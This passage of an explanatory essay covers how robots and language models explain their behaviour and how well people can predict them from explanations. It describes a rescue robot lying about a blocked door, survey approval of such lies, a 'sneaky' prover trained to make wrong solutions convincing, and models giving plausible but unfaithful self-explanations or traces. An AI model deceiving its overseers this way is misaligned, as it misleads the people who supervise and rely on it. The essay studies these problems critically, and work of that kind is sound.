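Repeating a task doesn't always make a change worthwhile. The barriers don't alter the robot's route, but other changes make its work longer every time. In a simulated task with trucks and packages, the program made no changes over 50 repetitions, because the robot's extra work would have kept adding up while people's surprise faded. Kulkarni and colleagues describe an extreme case, a robot locked in a cage, whose behaviour is perfectly explicable but useless.

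These results are all simulated, and nobody measured whether customers' surprise fades at that rate or whether barriers reduce it. Some of the simulated "changes" would in practice mean telling people about a new rule, which is itself an explanation. Still, barriers have a clear advantage over an explanation because a customer who has just walked in can see them.

### Explanations that satisfy but mislead

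An observer who is no longer surprised may still be wrong. A commander with an old map who sees the robot take the expected route will think it is the lowest-cost route, although in the figures above its cost was 16 and the robot could have taken one with a cost of 5.5. The robot has said nothing false, but its behaviour would badly mislead an engineer assessing its efficiency.

Searching for short explanations can also produce lies. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) describes a rescuer whose roundabout route puzzles a teammate with an old map. An honest explanation has to mention every pile of rubble in the way, but falsely saying that one door is blocked would explain the route just as well in fewer words. A program that only minimises the number of corrections to the teammate's map would therefore produce the false explanation.

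Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people about this and similar cases. Some imagined working with a human teammate, some imagined working with a robot, and some judged a robot working with a human. About 60% approved of telling a robot teammate the lie about the door. When people learned that the teammate would find out, approval fell unless that teammate was a robot. People were more comfortable with giving a true reason that had played no part in planning the route. Only 15% objected to giving a human teammate such a reason, and support was about ten points higher when a robot gave it. In Miller's terms, this is a justification rather than an explanation, and it may be a poor guide to what the robot will do next.

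This survey only weakly supports letting robots lie, because the scenario was an emergency with little time to talk and no participant had been deceived. It does show that designers can't rely on public disapproval to prevent deceptive explanations.

The original method already includes the simplest safeguard, which is to allow only corrections that agree with the robot's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that the robot could otherwise deceive people with statements it has marked as false. The rule is essential, but it checks explanations against the robot's model, not against the world. If the delivery robot mistakes a shadow for mud, "there is mud on the path" passes the check. A remote supervisor would accept this explanation, which would hide the fault that caused the detour.

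The rule also permits misleading omissions. A Fetch operator who is told only about the tucked arm still believes that the robot can travel safely with its torso raised. A lasting explanation reduces this danger and is worth the extra computing time when the observer will also operate the robot. But it covers only facts relevant to the plan being explained, so the operator needs separate instructions about everything else that could topple the robot.

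Another approach gives the observer more control. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), people ask contrastive questions, and each question adds a constraint to the planning problem. If someone asked why the delivery robot didn't cross the lawn, the robot would plan a route across it, and the person could compare that route's cost of 7 with the cost of 6 for going round. Because the person chose the alternative, the program can't satisfy them with one convenient fact. But both costs come from the robot's model, so they would be wrong if the model were mistaken.

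Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, acknowledge that a robot can use the same estimate of a person's beliefs to inform or deceive that person. They want designers to give such systems an "overarching goal of beneficence". This is a reasonable goal, but an inspector can't test for beneficence directly, and the lie in the rescue example was meant to help.

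An inspector can also check the facts in an explanation against evidence that the robot didn't supply, such as a photograph of the path, and test whether people who have heard the explanation can predict what the robot does next. A teammate who believes the lie about the door will expect the robot to avoid that door on later trips, and will be wrong when the robot goes through it.

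## Explaining what a language model will do

Suppose the bank also wants a language model to answer customers' messages, and a manager needs to know in advance what it will tell them. Selected demonstrations help much less here than with the delivery robot. The robot's choices depend on three weights, so two trips past mud can show an observer how it will behave at many other patches. Customers can write anything, and nobody can give the manager a short list of the features that affect the reply, so a dozen sample replies might show little more than how the model answers those dozen messages.

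Details that seem irrelevant can change a language model's answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, describe a mistake Gemma-3-27B made when explaining a script. The script contained the function randomNum(max, min), which picks a random whole number from 0 to one less than the first input, then adds the second input, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma answered that the range was 2 to 9, and got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs *a* and *b*, it got the range wrong only once in 30 attempts. Someone who saw the original mistake might conclude that Gemma is bad at arithmetic, and probably wouldn't suspect the input names.

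People can learn to predict what a language model will do if it has one familiar task, such as ranking posts by writing quality. For broader uses, they can ask the model why it answered as it did, but its reply, which researchers call a self-explanation, can be convincing without matching its behaviour.

### Guessing the answers to related questions

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proposed a test called counterfactual simulatability in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*. A reader sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then guesses how the model will answer related questions, called counterfactuals. For example, if the model's explanation is that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, the reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it correctly answers that they can't, its explanation has misled the reader about the model.

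The test produces two scores. Precision is the share of the reader's guesses that match the model's answers, leaving out questions on which the explanation gives no basis for a guess. Generality measures how varied the remaining questions are:

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 answered that a BLT is hard to get in Casablanca because it contains bacon and people in Muslim-majority countries don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it gave the opposite answer.

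Suppose the model had instead given one of two shorter explanations. The narrow one is "Pork is hard to find in Casablanca." The broad one is "Food and drink that a country's main religion forbids are hard to find there." The ten questions below test both. All the model's answers except the one about pork belly are invented.

| Is it hard to find… | Model's answer | Guess from narrow explanation | Guess from broad explanation |
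|---|---|---|---|
| a bacon sandwich in Casablanca? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ham pizza in Casablanca? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| pork chops in Casablanca? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| pork belly in Casablanca? | No | Yes (wrong) | Yes (wrong) |
| bacon in Riyadh? | Yes | None | Yes |
| pork in Karachi? | Yes | None | Yes |
| wine in Riyadh? | Yes | None | Yes |
| wine in Istanbul? | No | None | Yes (wrong) |
| beer in Casablanca? | No | None | Yes (wrong) |
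| a beefburger in Delhi? | No | None | Yes (wrong) |

The narrow explanation allows four guesses, of which three are right, so its precision is 75%. The broad one allows ten guesses, of which six are right, so its precision is 60%.

One way to measure the similarity of two questions is to divide the number of words they share by the number of different words in the two combined. Counting only the words for the food and the place, the average similarity is 0.25 for the four questions and 0.09 for all ten. Generality is one minus the average similarity, so the narrow explanation scores 0.75 and the broad one 0.91. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between generality and precision, so a broader explanation needn't be less precise.

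Researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that required several facts. People used the models' explanations to guess their answers, and the guesses matched GPT-3.5's answers 77% of the time and GPT-4's 81% to 84% of the time. This match rate, called precision, fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers made the models justify answers they had rejected, so the test could detect bad explanations. But precision was almost uncorrelated (about 0.02) with how factual and logical people found the explanations. Training models to write explanations that people like may therefore not help people predict what the models will do.

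These scores are hard to interpret because nobody measured how well people would have guessed without the explanations. A reader who knows only that GPT-4 answered that a BLT is hard to get in Casablanca might well expect the same answer about pork belly.

### Tests on newer models

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added the missing comparison. They measured how much of the possible improvement an explanation delivers:

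gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy is 70% without an explanation and 81% with one, the explanation removes 11 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the gain is 37%.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. In one task, the model judged whether a patient had heart disease, and then judged a patient who differed in one or two features, such as age. Five other language models predicted the second answer with and without the model's explanation of its first answer. Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions, by 11% to 37%. The average gain was 43% for judging whether patients had diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas.

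Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve.

About nine-tenths of the benefit came from information that another capable model could supply. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the average gain fell by 2 to 4 percentage points, from between 30% and 36%. The drop was consistent across five families of models, and the researchers take it as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack.

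These cases are also more like the robot's maps than the bank's messages, because each consists of a short list of features. Karvonen and colleagues studied open-ended conversations instead. They had a language model find unexpected behaviour in another model's replies, then edit the prompts to see what caused it. In one conversation, a request for a comedy produced a story of psychological decline because the request contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the phrase was changed to "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy.

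The researchers then trained models to explain such behaviour, and checked whether the explanations helped other models predict the effects of further edits. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Training a model just to predict whether an edit would change its behaviour worked better, but the trained model only did about as well as another model, Claude Opus 4.8, that had read the same conversation.

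Karvonen and colleagues also found no sign of special self-knowledge, since a different model trained on the same data predicted just as well. This doesn't directly contradict Mayne and colleagues, who compared written explanations from models without such training. Three tools that read the model's internal activity didn't help either. They usually detected both the behaviour and the phrase that caused it, but almost never the connection between them.

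Karvonen and colleagues looked for odd behaviour, so ordinary replies may be easier to explain. Still, their method suggests a better option than asking the model. To check whether a phrase in a customer's message affected the reply, the manager can change the phrase and run the message again, say 30 times. A full investigation of one behaviour, run by a language model, cost about one or two dollars.

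### How much people gain

The predictors in these newer tests were language models, and people may gain much less from explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Seeing its explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is 14 more correct answers in 700, which could be chance. Their average confidence rose far more, from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5.

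Language models judging the same kind of question gained about 15 or 30 percentage points, depending on the judge. This may be partly because they could decline to guess when they had too little information, whereas people always had to answer. Still, the gap between models and people is a good reason not to assume that an explanation will help both equally.

Participants' comments suggest why the explanations helped so little. The explanations were useful when the next question depended on a criterion that GPT-4 had stated, but some participants relied on persuasive details that didn't affect its answer. For example, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and one participant wrongly concluded that it would call police work dangerous.

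### Predicting longer replies

The bank's model will write whole messages, and nobody could guess their exact wording. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, therefore scored whether the points in an explanation appeared in the model's next output. For example, if a model's explanation is that its summary of a news article had to include the key event and a quotation, readers will expect both in its summary of another article.

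With GPT-4 Turbo, news summaries contained 81% to 89% of the expected points, while medical suggestions contained 51% to 59%. One detail can change medical advice. A model might tell someone with chest pain during exercise to warm up properly, but tell them to stop taking a high-caffeine supplement if they mention one.

The score for news is less impressive than it looks, because almost any summary would include the key event and the study had no comparison without explanations. The medical score is rough too, since GPT-4 Turbo also had to divide the explanations into points and made mistakes in 13 of 30. The bank's replies are probably more like the medical suggestions, because they depend on specialist knowledge and each customer's circumstances.

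### Reading the model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. Chen and colleagues found no clear difference in precision between these traces and justifications written after the answer, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* found none when language models did the judging. We might have expected the trace to be a better guide, because it is part of the model's input when the model produces its answer.

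Traces can also be hard to read. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four small models to answer questions about events that overlapped in time. They used four kinds of training text: traces from the model DeepSeek R1, summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, and short traces generated by an algorithm. Training on R1's traces produced the highest accuracy for three of the four models.

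The researchers then asked 100 people to rate the texts, with 25 people reading each kind. R1's traces scored an average of 3.4 out of 5 on questions about how easy they were to follow and how well they explained the answer. The algorithm's traces scored between 4.6 and 4.9. People also found R1's traces more mentally demanding (4.7 out of 5, compared with 2.3).

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use traces only to improve performance and write separate explanations for users. The ratings show that people dislike reading raw traces, but nobody in the study had to predict or check an answer. In several of the studies above, ratings of understanding were a poor guide to how well people could predict. A separate explanation might also leave out the one remark in the trace that shows what influenced the model. The manager could give customers a short explanation and keep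 the trace for investigating complaints.

### Training models to write clearer reasoning

Developers can also train a model to write reasoning that people can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this with school maths problems. They call a solution legible if it is clear and easy to check, whereas legible motion, in robotics, reveals a robot's goal. Each round of their training has two steps:

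1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using solutions from earlier rounds.
2. A larger model, the prover, practises two roles against it. In the helpful role, it earns the most for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns the most for solutions that are wrong but convince it anyway.

Although the training used only a small model as the checker, its effects carried over to people with limited time. As training went on, they got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's.

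The helpful prover, which wrote the clearer solutions, became more accurate than the model the researchers started with. It was still less accurate than a model trained only to get the right answer, whose solutions people found hard to check. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

A more legible model can be the better choice when someone checks its work, even if it makes more mistakes. Suppose one model is wrong 10% of the time and checkers catch half of its mistakes, so 5% of its answers are undetected mistakes. A more legible model might be wrong 15% of the time, but if checkers catch four-fifths of its mistakes, that figure falls to 3%, though the first model would still be better if nobody checked.

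This method needs training problems with known answers, which the bank would have for loan calculations but not for most letters. Legibility also differs from the kind of explanation the manager wants, because a customer could check a clear calculation of one loan's cost without learning what the model would output for another loan.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded a model's reasoning trace if a second model could use it to predict the first model's answer to a changed question. In one version, they added a cue to the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", and the second model had to predict how the first would answer without the cue. When a trace did not mention the cue's influence, the first model rewrote it to state that influence and was trained on the new version.

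This training raised a score for detecting the influence of cues by 35 points. With more varied changes, such as asking the same question about something else, accuracy rose by only 2 points. The benefit did not extend to cues that argued against an answer. The method therefore looks useful for known influences, such as customers' own opinions, but it won't prepare the manager for an influence that nobody has thought of. The trained model may also defer to the professor as much as before, because the training rewards it only for saying that it defers.

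A bigger model won't necessarily solve the problem. Hase and Potts found that, before training, larger models' traces were no more faithful than smaller models', and Mayne and colleagues found that increasing size beyond a modest level made no clear difference.

### Letting the model teach

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* proposes a different approach, in which the model builds a picture of what the user believes and uses it to decide what to explain next. This resembles Lee's closed loop, except that the agent being explained also does the teaching. If the manager said, "I thought you would never discuss interest rates," the model could correct that belief without explaining everything else it does.

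The objection is that a model that knows what the manager believes can choose an explanation that satisfies the manager without correcting any mistaken beliefs. A robot can do the same when it knows which parts of a teammate's map are out of date. The proposal includes the caveat that it is less suitable for high-stakes situations where the model might be deceptive, because a conversation may leave out more than a direct inspection of the model would.

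A model could mislead the manager without intending to. If its developers trained it to satisfy users, it might learn to give plausible accounts instead of accurate ones. Chen and colleagues found that more plausible explanations were hardly any more precise than less plausible ones. The sneaky prover shows that training can make wrong answers harder for people to spot.

Such teaching is also hard to evaluate, because the user's replies shape the lesson. Two managers who ask different questions will get different explanations, so a recording of one conversation can't show how well the model would teach someone else.

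When Limpijankit and colleagues gave the model its earlier explanation, its new outputs matched that explanation perfectly. Follow-up questions in the same conversation could therefore make even a poor explanation look accurate, so the manager should use a separate conversation to test what they have learned.

To test whether the lesson helped the manager, a colleague could write 20 new customer messages without consulting the model. Some should differ only in wording, and some should include the customer's own opinion. The manager would predict the main points of each reply, and the colleague would then collect several replies to each message, each in a new conversation. If the manager predicts no better than someone who has read a few sample replies but no explanations, the lesson has not helped, even if it seemed clear.
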